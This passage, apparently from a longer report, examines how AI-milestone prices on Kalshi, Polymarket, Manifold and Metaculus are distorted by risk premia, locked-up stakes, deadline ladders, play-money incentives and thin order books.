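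Comparing event contracts with options on AI shares would not isolate the risk premium. A put option pays if a share falls below a set price, so a trader could compare it with a contract that defines the burst as a fall in the same share by the same date. But people who buy put options are also paying for protection against a crash, so both prices would include a risk premium. As with Bitcoin, the comparison could still show that Polymarket's customers were overpaying relative to professional investors.

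AI contracts of this type could easily carry larger premia than sports contracts. A football result makes almost nobody richer or poorer except through the bet itself, and a firm that takes the other side of a thousand matches can expect its wins and losses to even out. A firm that sold protection against an AI crash, a halt in AI investment and a collapse in the price of computing power might have to pay out on all three in the same month, when its own shares and credit were also under strain, so it would want a premium for taking that risk.

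## What does a wait of years do to the price of an AI milestone?

An exchange keeps both traders' money until a contract settles, which economists call capital lock-up. The wait hardly matters for a contract on next month's best AI model. But Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 had almost four years to run in April 2026, and traders could not keep the money they staked on it in a savings account or in shares. A trader can sell her contract early, but the buyer then takes on the rest of the wait. Even traders who agree on the odds and have nothing to hedge will therefore pay less for a contract with a long wait, and this reduction is called the settlement discount.

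### A certain dollar for 96 cents

If a bank pays 4% a year, a dollar that is certain to arrive in one year is worth 96.2 cents today, because 96.2 cents in the bank would grow to a dollar. A certain dollar in four years is worth 85.5 cents. Anyone who pays more than that for a contract that pays a dollar in four years would do better at the bank, even if she knows it will pay out.

Polymarket once had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months its NO side sold for about 96 cents. That price implies a 4% chance of his return if it is read as a probability. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that buying NO would have earned about 4.2% over most of a year, close to what a savings account paid, so traders may have had no doubt that NO would win.

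Gebele and Matthes write the price as

p = q × D(τ)

where τ is the time until the contract pays and D(τ) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If traders require a return of r a year, D(τ) = 1/(1 + r)^τ. The required return covers the interest they could earn elsewhere, the inconvenience of not having the cash, and the risk that the exchange fails or settles the contract wrongly.

Working out D from a price normally requires q, which nobody can observe. Gebele and Matthes avoid this by using contracts on which q is close to 1, so that the price is close to D. They took Polymarket contracts that were open for at least two weeks and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. One was on whether the Earth is flat, and another was on whether US inflation would reach 8.1% in 2025. For each length of time left until settlement, they used only the very highest prices, where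 the least doubt presumably remained, and calculated the yearly return that a buyer would earn.

They then checked whether this discount explains why long-dated prices are less accurate. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, every extra 100 days until settlement widened the gap between the average payout and the price by about 1.7 cents. The table shows how much of that widening disappears when each price is divided by D.

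| Prices used to estimate D | Average return a year | Widening per extra 100 days | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 1.7 cents | – |
| The highest | 3.06% | 0.9 cents | 48% |
| The top 0.1% | 4.36% | 0.7 cents | 60% |
| The top 0.5% | 6.89% | 0.2 cents | 88% |

The correction worked slightly better still when Gebele and Matthes estimated D from one set of events and applied it to others.

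The true shares are probably lower. Gebele and Matthes dropped markets in which a favourite's price later collapsed. A favourite with a year to run has more time to collapse than one with a week to run, so leaving out the failures could by itself make long-dated favourites look too cheap. They acknowledge that any doubt remaining in the highest prices also inflates the estimated discount. The correction improved accuracy only modestly, reducing the measured calibration error by 20% and the Brier score by less than 1% for contracts more than 180 days from settlement. No single discount suits every year, because the returns Polymarket's traders required were higher in its early days and fell from late 2024.

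### Prices at which nobody trades

The formula p = q × D cannot hold for both sides of a contract. If it did, YES and NO together would cost D, which is less than the full dollar the exchange needs to cover the payout.

Suppose an AI milestone has a deadline four years away, and everyone gives it a 10% chance and requires a return of 5% a year. The discount factor D is then 1/1.05⁴, or 0.823, so YES is worth 0.10 × 0.823 = 8.2 cents and NO is worth 0.90 × 0.823 = 74 cents. Together they are worth 82 cents, but the pair costs a dollar. Nobody will pay more than 8.2 cents for YES, and nobody will buy NO unless it costs 74 cents or less, which means a YES price of at least 26 cents. Between about 8 and 26 cents, no one has a reason to trade. If an exchange displays a YES price of 20 cents, that is twice the probability everyone believes, and no trader can earn the required return by correcting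 it.

Even someone who is certain that the milestone will not happen would pay at most 82.3 cents for NO, so she would not bet against YES until its price reached 17.7 cents. The range is also lopsided because Polymarket's deadline contracts pay YES as soon as the event happens, while NO holders have to wait for the deadline. If the milestone would come after two years on average, YES is worth 9.1 cents instead of 8.2, but NO is still worth only 74 cents.

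Page and Clemen, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out this no-trade region for any price. Let b be the amount to which a dollar would grow elsewhere during the wait. At a price p, a trader stays out if her probability q satisfies

1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb

If money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of b = 1.2, roughly four years at 5%, a contract at 80 cents attracts buyers only if they put the chance above 96%, and sellers only if they put it below 76%. Buyers need a larger gap between their estimate and the price because they lock up 80 cents, while sellers lock up 20. As the wait grows, buyers of favourites therefore drop out faster than sellers, and the price drifts down towards 50 cents. With long shots, sellers lock up more than buyers, so the price drifts up. This produces a favourite-longshot bias even if nobody's beliefs are mistaken.

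As this predicts, the bias Page and Clemen found on Intrade, a now-closed exchange, was stronger long before the outcome than close to it. They had about 513,000 trades in 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted about a month or longer. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents 87.4%. In politics, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%.

But the interest lost at ordinary rates while money is tied up cannot be the whole explanation. In the second half of the data, buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it returned 9.55% on average, and it would have taken a discount rate of 25% a year to erase that profit. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders do have such high rates. A gambler who ties up her money for a year can't bet with it again during that year, and a skilled trader who makes 2% on each trade earns more than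 10% in five trades.

At an interest rate of 5%, the model predicts that no one should buy a one-year contract above 95 cents or sell one below 5 cents, but some people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen think that the traders who remain at such prices may enjoy the bet itself or want to influence the price that others see. If a contract on an AI milestone is at 4 cents with years to run, its quoted price may come mostly from these traders.

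### Interest on stakes

An exchange can shrink the no-trade region by paying interest on the money it holds. In the four-year milestone example, suppose it pays 3.5% a year on the value of each position and prices don't change. At a required return of 5%, four years of interest has a present value of about 12% of the stake, so both sides can pay more. The table gives the range of YES prices at which nobody trades when everyone believes the chance is 10%.

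| Return traders require | No interest | 3.5% interest on positions |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 8.5 to 23 cents | 9.8 to 12 cents |
| 5% a year | 8.2 to 26 cents | 9.4 to 15 cents |
| 10% a year | 6.8 to 39 cents | 7.7 to 31 cents |

Interest nearly makes up for the wait for people who would otherwise hold government bonds. It helps much less for people who would otherwise hold shares and expect them to return 10% a year, and this group probably includes many who follow AI closely.

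Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, at an announced rate of 4.05%. In early December 2026 it paid 3.50% on cash and positions to US customers with an average balance of at least $250, and could change the rate at any time. Polymarket paid 4%, but only on selected events. In March 2026 it listed 13, all on elections, national leaders and the war in Ukraine, so holders of AI contracts on Polymarket earned no interest while they waited.

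Polymarket's selective rewards may even have made matters worse for AI contracts. A trader who holds both YES and NO in a rewarded market earns 4% whatever the outcome, so she may want more than 4% to lock up money in a market without rewards. Gebele and Matthes point out this effect but do not yet see it clearly in the data.

Both exchanges calculate interest on a position's current market value. If a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250, not on the $500 she paid. Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000, and the bias was still present there.

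Few long-dated contracts have settled since the exchanges began paying interest, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) used simulated traders instead. Each of 400 markets had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. The true chance of the event was 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws as a clue to it. Traders could put their remaining money into a safe asset that paid 4% a year or a risky one that paid 10% on average. Half of the markets settled after four days and half after two years.

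The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the average pricing error, compared with about 6 points in a theoretical model that Maresca adapted to the experiment. Interest on positions removed about 83% of the increase. The wait affected participation much more. Traders invested 75% of their wealth when contracts lasted four days, 17% when they lasted two years without interest, and 62% when they lasted two years with interest.

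The estimate of 0.72 points is probably too low for real markets. Maresca left out cautious traders, who in trial runs kept nearly all their money in the other assets, and the simulated traders did not enjoy gambling. On Intrade, prices at 20 and 80 cents were off by 5 to 11 points when the wait was longer than 100 days. Some of that gap must reflect who was trading, and a market on AGI attracts enthusiasts as well as investors.

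Kalshi's prices suggest that waiting now costs traders little there. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stayed closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, although the two exchanges differ in much besides interest. Quantcha's *What Kalshi’s Margin Filing Means for Options Premium Sellers* examined Kalshi's favourites in finance and economics on 29 September 2026. The typical favourite cost about 96 cents whether it settled in two months or two years. On contracts with more than a year to run, the median return would be about 1.6% a year if every favourite won. Kalshi's interest brings that to roughly 5%, a reasonable return for waiting. But if waiting set these prices, the two-year favourites would have been cheaper than the two-month ones.

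Kalshi's clearing house also applied to the CFTC in September 2026 to let some professional traders post only part of their stake up front, with the easiest terms on contracts far from settlement. In Quantcha's illustration, a trader who posts a fifth of the 96 cents earns 7.5% a year instead of 1.5%. Professionals who could do this would find it worthwhile to bet against overpriced long shots that others leave alone.

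Polymarket releases money early in some markets where only one of several outcomes can happen. Suppose five companies compete for the best AI model and four of them have almost no chance. Someone who holds NO on all four is sure of at least $3, because at most one of the four can win. Polymarket lets her exchange the four contracts for $3 in cash and a YES contract on the fifth company. Only the fourth dollar stays locked up until settlement, so the discount on each NO contract is a quarter of the usual size. If a guaranteed dollar at settlement is worth 96 cents today, each NO should cost 99 cents. The method does not suit contracts with different deadlines for the same milestone, because more than one can come true. For example, AGI before 2028 would also count as AGI before 2030.

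### From deadlines to yearly chances

Exchanges often list one milestone with several deadlines. Solflare showed April 2026 prices of 15, 26 and 44 cents for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, 2028 and 2030. As with the thresholds for GPU rents, subtracting one price from the next gives the chance that the announcement comes between those two deadlines.

| Period | Chance of an announcement | Chance if none has come before |
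|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | 15% | 15% |
| 2027 | 11% | 13% |
| 2028 and 2029 | 18% | 24% |
| Not before 2030 | 56% | – |

For 2027, the figure in the right-hand column is 11/85.

No contract separates 2028 from 2029. A common way to fill the gap is to assume that an announcement, if it has not already happened, is equally likely on every day between the two deadlines. The chance of no announcement falls from 74% to 56% over the two years, which is a factor of 0.87 a year (the square root of 56/74). Each year therefore has a 13% chance of an announcement if none has come before, the same as in 2027. The unconditional chances are 9.6% for 2028 and 8.4% for 2029. By the same method, the price for the rest of 2026 corresponds to about 20% a year, so traders appeared to think an announcement more likely in the near future than later.

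Subtracting one price from another also combines the errors in both. Earlier in 2026, Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, listed YES at 28 cents and NO at 73 cents for the 2028 deadline, and YES at 48 cents and NO at 57 cents for the 2030 deadline. A trader could therefore sell YES at 27 cents for the 2028 deadline and 43 cents for the 2030 deadline. The chance for 2028 and 2029 together ranged from 15% to 21%, depending on which prices one subtracts.

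The wait makes prices for later deadlines even less reliable. If traders require a 5% return and earn 3.5% interest, only those who put the probability between 14% and 15% would stay out at a price of 15 cents for before 2027. At the 44-cent price for before 2030, everyone from 41% to 47% would stay out, and without interest that range would widen to 33% to 53%.

Lock-up may also explain part of the strange pattern in Kalshi's newer contract on any company announcing AGI. Its June 2026 prices implied that the yearly chance would drop from 19% in 2029 to 7% in 2030. With the same required return and interest, people would hold off buying at those prices even if they put the chances at 67% before 2029, 75% before 2030 and 78% before 2031. The yearly chance would then still drop steeply, from 25% to 14%. Waiting could explain at most this much, because a contract that pays as soon as the announcement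 comes ties up the buyer's money for less time.

### Whether it happens and when

Even without these distortions, a ladder may be little help in predicting dates. Fan, Sun and Zhao tested this in October 2026, in *Whether Is Not When*, with 338 Polymarket ladders on geopolitical conflicts. On 21 February 2026, for example, a contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders saw a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year, and a 27% chance (20/75) that it would come by 28 February if it came that year. The strike took place on 28 February.

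Fan and colleagues scored each ladder by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the score splits exactly into a part for whether the event happens and a part for when. With just those two deadlines, the Iran ladder gave the outcome a probability of 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20, and

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27, or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

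A perfect forecast scores zero. The traders lost little for doubting that there would be a strike and a lot for expecting it later.

Fan and colleagues measured how much information the prices added by comparing each part of the score with a simple forecast. The forecast of whether an event would happen was the share of similar ladders whose event had happened. The forecast of when it would happen kept the market's overall probability but gave every day until the last deadline the same chance. Over 12,573 daily readings, prices improved on the first forecast by 0.25 bits and on the second by 0.04 bits. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and even that is uncertain because the confidence interval for the timing gain includes zero.

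Fan and colleagues used prices from one day before each of 42 events to estimate when traders expected it to happen. Their estimate was the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more, and it was typically 18 days too late. Almost all the information about timing came from days when the ladder implied at least an even chance of the event. When the implied chance was below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than the simple forecast did.

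Warnings that an event would happen within a week were right more often when they came from the whole ladder of deadlines than from a single contract, but they preceded fewer of the events. The single contract is the first one with a deadline at least a week away, so its price also includes the chance that the event happens between the end of that week and the deadline. The ladder estimate uses all the deadlines to work out the chance for the week alone, with the same assumption of an equal daily chance as for 2028 and 2029. When the single contract stood at 50 cents or more, the event followed within the week 24% of the time, compared with 45% for the ladder estimate. These warnings preceded 44% of the events for the single contract and 19% for the ladder estimate.

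All of these ladders concern wars, ceasefires, sanctions and diplomacy on one exchange, and they come from only 45 separate conflicts. AI milestones could be easier to date, because companies plan their launches and sometimes announce them ahead of time. One day ahead, Polymarket's prices pointed to the right outcome for all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, which had public dates, but for only 56% of the geopolitical events. An AGI announcement has no published date, and the OpenAI ladder reached only 44% at its last deadline, a level at which the geopolitical ladders held almost no information about timing. Its price for an announcement before 2030 is probably more reliable than how it splits that chance among 2027, 2028 and 2029.

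## Are play-money and reputation forecasts free of these distortions?

A trader who bets on AGI arriving before 2030 gives up almost four years of returns on her stake, and she may be hedging as well as betting on what she believes. People who forecast AI on Manifold or Metaculus risk none of their savings, so their forecasts are a natural check on Kalshi and Polymarket prices, provided that these forecasters still have good reasons to be accurate.

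### What participants gain

Manifold's users cannot turn their mana into cash. Manifold describes its traders as competing for "social prestige and a sense of progression", and its leagues award extra mana to the best performers. Users can also donate mana to charity, as *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) notes, but the sums are tiny. In 2024 Manifold raised the amount of mana needed to donate one dollar from 100 to 1,000, according to *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*. At that rate, the Ṁ288 in the market on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI was worth 29 cents.

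Some Metaculus tournaments add cash prizes to the usual scores and rankings. A Metaculus employee wrote in a comment on Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that Metaculus also pays a team of Pro Forecasters, chosen from the top 0.2% of its community, to share and explain their predictions.

Play money and reputation give nobody a reason to hedge. A translator who loses her work to AI can't pay her rent with mana, Manifold's play money, so a payout is worth about the same to her whether or not the event happens. If she buys YES, she thinks the event is likely or she enjoys the bet. Forecasters also give up less by waiting for a question to settle. Metaculus users have no money locked up, and Manifold users lock up only mana, though a skilled trader would still rather use hers on questions that settle soon.

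Forecasts of extinction are still distorted, as they are in event contracts. A forecaster who cares only about her score should put the chance that AI kills everyone at zero, whatever she believes, because the site can score her answer only if people survive.

Low stakes also weaken the reward for correcting an error. Suppose a Manifold question stands at 50% and a trader knows that the true chance is 30%. If she bets Ṁ1,000 on NO without moving the price, she gains Ṁ400 on average, which is worth 40 cents if she donates it to charity. The same bet with $1,000 on Kalshi would earn her $400 on average before fees. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes a forgotten Manifold market on whether Donald Trump would be president on 1 January 2026. Its price was 10 points above current markets on whether he would win the election, although he was very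 unlikely to be president without winning. The writer, a trader who had found the market, came to treat Manifold as a game.

Play money also does little to discourage wishful betting. An admirer of OpenAI can back it every month without losing anything she will miss, whereas on a real-money exchange the habit would eventually empty her account.

A large mana balance doesn't always come from good forecasting either. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* complains that users earned mana by writing popular questions, and that several of the highest earners had used puppet accounts. A defender of the site replied that rule changes had since ended most of these practices. Any that remain affect prices, because traders with more mana can move prices further. Yang estimates that forecasts made without real money were also biased, with λ negative on Manifold and positive on Metaculus.

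### Scoring an honest answer

A site that collects probabilities needs a rule that makes honesty pay. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets her best average score by reporting the probability she believes. ProbabilityFootball, an online contest on American football, used

score = 100 − 400 × (probability given to the losing team)²

If a forecaster believes that a team has a 70% chance and reports r, she can expect

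100 − 400 × [0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²] = 16 − 400(r − 0.7)²

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely earns 16 points on average by reporting 70%, and zero on average by reporting 90% or 50%. The logarithmic score that Fan and colleagues used for the Iran ladder is also proper.

Prizes can undo this. If ten people who all think a team has a 70% chance of winning compete for one prize on a single game, and all answer 70%, each has a 10% chance of the prize. Someone who answers 71% instead loses only 0.04 points on average, but she takes the prize whenever the team wins, which is 70% of the time. Her rivals can then answer higher still. The contest can settle with seven people answering 100% and three answering 0%, because each then has a 10% chance of the prize and nobody can improve it by switching. The average answer is still 70%, but the median is 100%, and no one has reported her real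 belief.

Real contests cover many questions, so luck matters less and honest forecasters tend to rise in the rankings. Someone far behind near the end still has an incentive to gamble, but spreading the prizes weakens that incentive. Hypermind, a play-money market running since 2014, shares a few thousand euros a year among its best traders in proportion to their profits (Servan-Schreiber 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*), so a slightly larger profit brings only a slightly larger prize.

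### A bet over a bottle of wine

Emile Servan-Schreiber, who runs Hypermind, has argued for more than twenty years that prediction markets do not need money. In 2003, when he ran the play-money exchange NewsFutures, he bet the economist Justin Wolfers a bottle of wine that its prices would match those of a real-money market, as he recounts in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026).

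Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and two colleagues settled the bet with 208 American football games in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004). They took the last price before noon on the day of each game from NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, and from TradeSports, an Irish real-money exchange where customers traded an average of $7,530 per contract. NewsFutures had about 100 traders per game. It gave free tokens to newcomers and to players who had nearly run out, and its richest players could bid for a few prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in the ProbabilityFootball contest against 1,947 people.

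| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Average of the contestants' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 | – |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% | – |
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| Rank in the contest after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th | 39th |

Servan-Schreiber won the wine bet. Prices on the two markets differed by 3.4 points on average, so traders were not simply copying one market's prices to the other. Trading on TradeSports towards the NewsFutures price whenever the two differed would have earned 4.8%, and the reverse strategy 8.0%, so the best estimate probably lay between the two prices. Favourites had slightly higher prices on NewsFutures, as one might expect where players compete for rank.

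Football may be the easiest subject for play money. Newspapers analyse every team and bookmakers publish odds, so a trader needs little private research. Rosenbloom and Notz repeated the comparison on other subjects, and *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) summarises their results. In baseball, basketball and hockey, play-money and real-money markets were equally accurate, within the limits of the data. Real money did significantly better at predicting whether the Dow Jones index would rise or fall each day, and in a small group of other events that included tennis, golf and politics. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that well-informed people take their knowledge to real-money markets when no bookmaker has published it.

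They also suggested that losing traders stay in play-money markets, whereas on a real-money exchange they run out of cash and leave. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite, that a trader on a play-money site can become rich only by forecasting well, while a real-money trader may have inherited her fortune. By that reasoning, a play-money market should improve as good forecasters accumulate tokens. Gruca and colleagues tested this on more than 500 films on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game about box-office revenue, and found no significant improvement between 1999 and 2002. New and less knowledgeable players may have offset any gain.

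Gruca and colleagues also compared the game with the Iowa markets on 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. The errors they list average 31% for the play-money forecasts and 41% for the Iowa forecasts, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was a weak test of whether real money affects accuracy, because Iowa limited each trader to $500, and in about half of its film markets all the traders were students whom the organisers had given $5 or $10.

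Servan-Schreiber, who owns Hypermind, has since compared it with two real-money exchanges on four political upsets of 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Trump's election. Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, but four events are too few to be conclusive, and he chose them himself. In the 2022 US midterm elections Manifold beat PredictIt and Polymarket but lost to Metaculus and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, according to a user's comment on Manifold. The same user estimated that the result of such a comparison on a single election is about 80% chance and 20% skill.

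Real money seems to help most when a question needs private research, and only if enough is at stake. In 2024 Kalshi ran markets on individual House of Representatives districts for just six days. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that low volume weakened incentives in those markets and that accuracy suffered. Many AI contracts are small too, so real money probably helps them less than it helps markets on a presidential race.

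### What the recent records show

How well calibrated a site looks can depend on how the analyst summarizes each market's prices. Suppose a market on a coin toss spends the first half of its life at 50%, before the toss, and the second half at 100% or 0%, after it. The price is right at every moment, but its average is 75% when the coin lands heads and 25% when it lands tails. An analyst who used averages would find that "75%" events always happen and "25%" events never do, which would make the site look very underconfident. A commenter gave this example in *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city*, a discussion of an accuracy-tracking website. With prices taken at the midpoint of each market's life, Manifold looked almost perfectly calibrated and Kalshi slightly overconfident, while Metaculus still looked underconfident.

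Manifold's *Calibration* page gave a Brier score of 0.174 in January 2026. Manifold calculates it from a random 2% of past trades, about 90,000, on settled yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders, so questions with more trades count for more. Manifold warns that large mistaken trades may make the market look less accurate than it is, because other traders usually correct them at once. The score isn't comparable with one that another site calculated from daily prices on different questions.

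Wasabipesto, who developed the accuracy-tracking site *Calibration City*, tried to solve this by matching 931 markets on the same events across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Kalshi led by a few percent in 2025, but there was no clear winner across all topics. Metaculus was the best on scientific questions. Manifold, whose co-founder Austin Chen donated to the project, ranked low.

Servan-Schreiber used some of these scores to compare Hypermind with Polymarket and Kalshi. Hypermind's Brier score at the midpoint of its markets was 0.119, compared with 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi after he reweighted their scores to match Hypermind's mix of subjects. However, the questions differed across platforms, and Hypermind's went back to 2014. Hypermind's score also counts each outcome of a many-way race as a separate forecast, which adds easy long shots to the average. Servan-Schreiber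 concludes only that the three are in the same range. Only 4% of Hypermind's markets concerned science, technology or health.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that forecasts improved as trading volume rose from Ṁ100 to Ṁ10,000, then stopped improving. At the lowest volumes, they were only mildly better than a guess based on how often Manifold questions resolve YES. By that standard, a question with Ṁ288 in trading volume deserves little attention.

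### Manifold's six months with cash

Manifold also let users trade for money from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)*. For selected questions, it opened a second market in "sweepcash", a token that winners could redeem for dollars. The two markets shared a page, a question and a comment thread, so little besides the reward differed. Manifold's *Which one is the most accurate prediction market?* warned users that the two could show different odds.

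Manifold's paired mana and sweepcash markets are close to an ideal experiment on how money affects a forecast, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of their prices. Any comparison would have to account for other differences between the markets. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, only residents of 46 US states could trade in sweepcash, while anyone could use mana. Staff chose the sweepcash questions and preferred those that would settle soon, which leaves out most AGI questions. Sweepcash traders could withdraw only what they had won from a settled market, so someone who bought at 30 cents and sold at 50 could not cash out the profit straight away. This penalised the quick trades that normally correct a price. The question's author settled the mana market and Manifold's staff settled the sweepcash one, so the two could in principle have settled differently.

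Manifold ended its sweepcash experiment partly because few people used it. It told its investors in 2025 that sweepcash had made the site confusing and that measures of new users' engagement rose after the shutdown.

### The same AI question in two places

Comparisons across platforms are hardest for the AI questions people care about most, because each site defines the event differently. Kalshi's AGI contract depends on what OpenAI announces. Metaculus questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI depend on what a system can do. On Manifold, whoever wrote the question usually decides how it settles, so the price partly reflects traders' guesses about that person's judgement.

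Definitions can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. Rewording a question without changing the definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. A gap of a few years between Metaculus and Kalshi's series of AGI deadlines may therefore reflect the wording alone, so it can't be used to measure a risk premium.

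Leaderboard questions are easier to match because the source, date and hour are public. On the LiveBench contract, Kalshi's traders and the panel of eight forecasters were about 25 points apart in August. That gap is seven times the average difference between TradeSports and NewsFutures, and too large for four months of interest or ordinary hedging to explain. More likely, one of the two groups misjudged the race.

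Even a close match between sites is weaker evidence than it looks. Manifold users can copy Polymarket's odds, so equal prices on the two sites may not be independent estimates.

### The labour automation tournament

Metaculus, a reputation platform, covers AI's effects on jobs in far more detail than the exchanges do. Its Labor Automation Tournament asks for forecasts of employment and wages in particular occupations, trade-school certificates, the prospects of people starting their careers, and broader economic figures. The site combines the answers in a public "hub" for policymakers, employers and students. Of the $35,000 in prizes, $30,000 rewards accuracy and $5,000 rewards good comments. Pro Forecasters and outside specialists also contribute.

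Empiricrafting had said that Metaculus's contests on such questions had few participants and small rewards, which prompted the employee's comment. It argues that hardly anyone is paid enough to work out which occupations will shrink, and when. A displaced bookkeeper may need years to retrain, and she has to know which jobs will still exist when she finishes. Empiricrafting wants AI companies and donors to subsidise one-, two- and five-year real-money markets on official US statistics, which cover about 830 occupations.

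Such markets would have the distortions that Metaculus avoids, since worried bookkeepers could use them to hedge and a five-year contract would tie up their money. Empiricrafting acknowledges in a footnote that hedging could bias the prices. Paying forecasters directly, as Metaculus does, funds some of the missing research without creating a reason to hedge. Neither approach isolates the effect of AI, and nor do the exchanges' unemployment markets.

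A $30,000 prize is still small for this work. A specialist who could forecast employment in dozens of occupations better than anyone else would probably earn more by selling the analysis to an employer.

### Who answers AI questions

Manifold told its investors that a significant fraction of its active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and finance firms such as Jane Street and Bridgewater. It planned to attract more people from technology and finance and to become the leading site for AI forecasting. These users know a great deal about AI, but many chose their jobs because they expect it to matter, so their forecasts may be wrong in the same direction.

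Some evidence suggests that forecasters' backgrounds matter. Empiricrafting cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI experts tended to predict faster economic growth than economists did. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than the median of 2047 among surveyed researchers. But that survey took place in 2023, before much of the recent progress, and its question set a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

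On Kalshi, a sceptic who thinks enthusiasts have pushed a price too high can win money from them. On Manifold she can win only play money, called mana, and on Metaculus only a better rank, possibly years later. Sceptics who don't already enjoy forecasting therefore have little reason to join either site. Manifold's users are close to the technology, which may have made their middle estimate for AGI, 2036, too early, or may have made them better informed than the sceptics who stayed away.

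## What do thin trading and insiders do to prices?

Real money gives AI sceptics a reason to bet against enthusiasts, but only if there is enough money on the other side to make the research worthwhile. Sceptics also have to consider who is taking their bets, since the other trader on a contract about OpenAI's next release might work at OpenAI.

### Spread, depth and stale prices

Traders judge a market's liquidity, or how easily they can buy and sell in it, by three measures. The spread is the gap between the lowest price anyone offers to sell at and the highest price anyone offers to pay. Depth is the number of contracts on offer close to those prices. Volume is the amount people have traded so far.

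On 4 November, YES on the favourite in Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation could be bought for 68.3 cents and sold for 62.7 cents, a spread of 5.6 cents. Someone who put the chance at 67% would have expected to lose money by trading at either price, so she had no reason to accept those offers and correct the midpoint of 65.5 cents. Earlier in the year, the spreads on Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI were 1 cent for the 2028 deadline and 5 cents for the 2030 deadline.

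Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured spreads in 600 Polymarket markets, mostly on cryptocurrencies and sport. Spreads were typically about 4% of the midpoint for contracts near 50 cents and 13% to 18% for contracts under 10 cents. The spread on Anthropic's valuation contract was 8.5%, about twice that of a typical contract near 50 cents. Spreads on heavily traded American shares are a few hundredths of a percent.

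A price goes stale when the news changes and nobody trades. The last trade may be weeks old, and the midpoint between the best bid and ask can also mislead if it rests on forgotten offers. Pricing errors can also persist. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that random trades in an experiment on Manifold still affected prices weeks later, especially in markets with few traders. Random trades contain no information, so other traders could have profited by reversing them immediately.

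Thin order books also hide moderate opinions. Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, models a book in which people whose estimates are close to the midpoint seldom leave visible offers. The visible offers come from people with more extreme views, so the book may make traders seem to disagree more than they do.

### Hanson's automated market maker

A market can avoid an empty order book by letting a program take the other side of every trade. The best-known formula for such a program is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead, but the formula makes it easy to see how depth affects prices.

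Let y be the number of YES contracts the program has sold, n the number of NO contracts, and B a number that the operator chooses. The program keeps a running total

C = B × ln(e^(y/B) + e^(n/B))

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of YES is

p = e^(y/B) / (e^(y/B) + e^(n/B))

From the two formulas, C = n − B × ln(1 − p). Someone who buys only YES leaves n unchanged, so moving the price from a to b costs her

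B × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With B = $100, a trader who moves YES from 20% to 40% pays 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about $29, for 98 contracts. If 40% is the true chance, the contracts pay out $39 on average, so her whole reward for finding and correcting a 20-point error is about $10. With B = $10,000, the same correction costs $2,877 and earns $1,046 on average.

The program has no spread, so anyone whose estimate differs from the price can gain by buying a little. In the Anthropic order book, anyone whose estimate was between 62.7% and 68.3% stayed out or had to post an offer and wait. The operator funds the program and can lose up to B × ln 2 on a market opened at 50%, which is $69 when B is $100 and $6,931 when B is $10,000.

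### Do busier markets forecast better?

One would expect so, because depth rewards research. The evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns markets that were never very thin.

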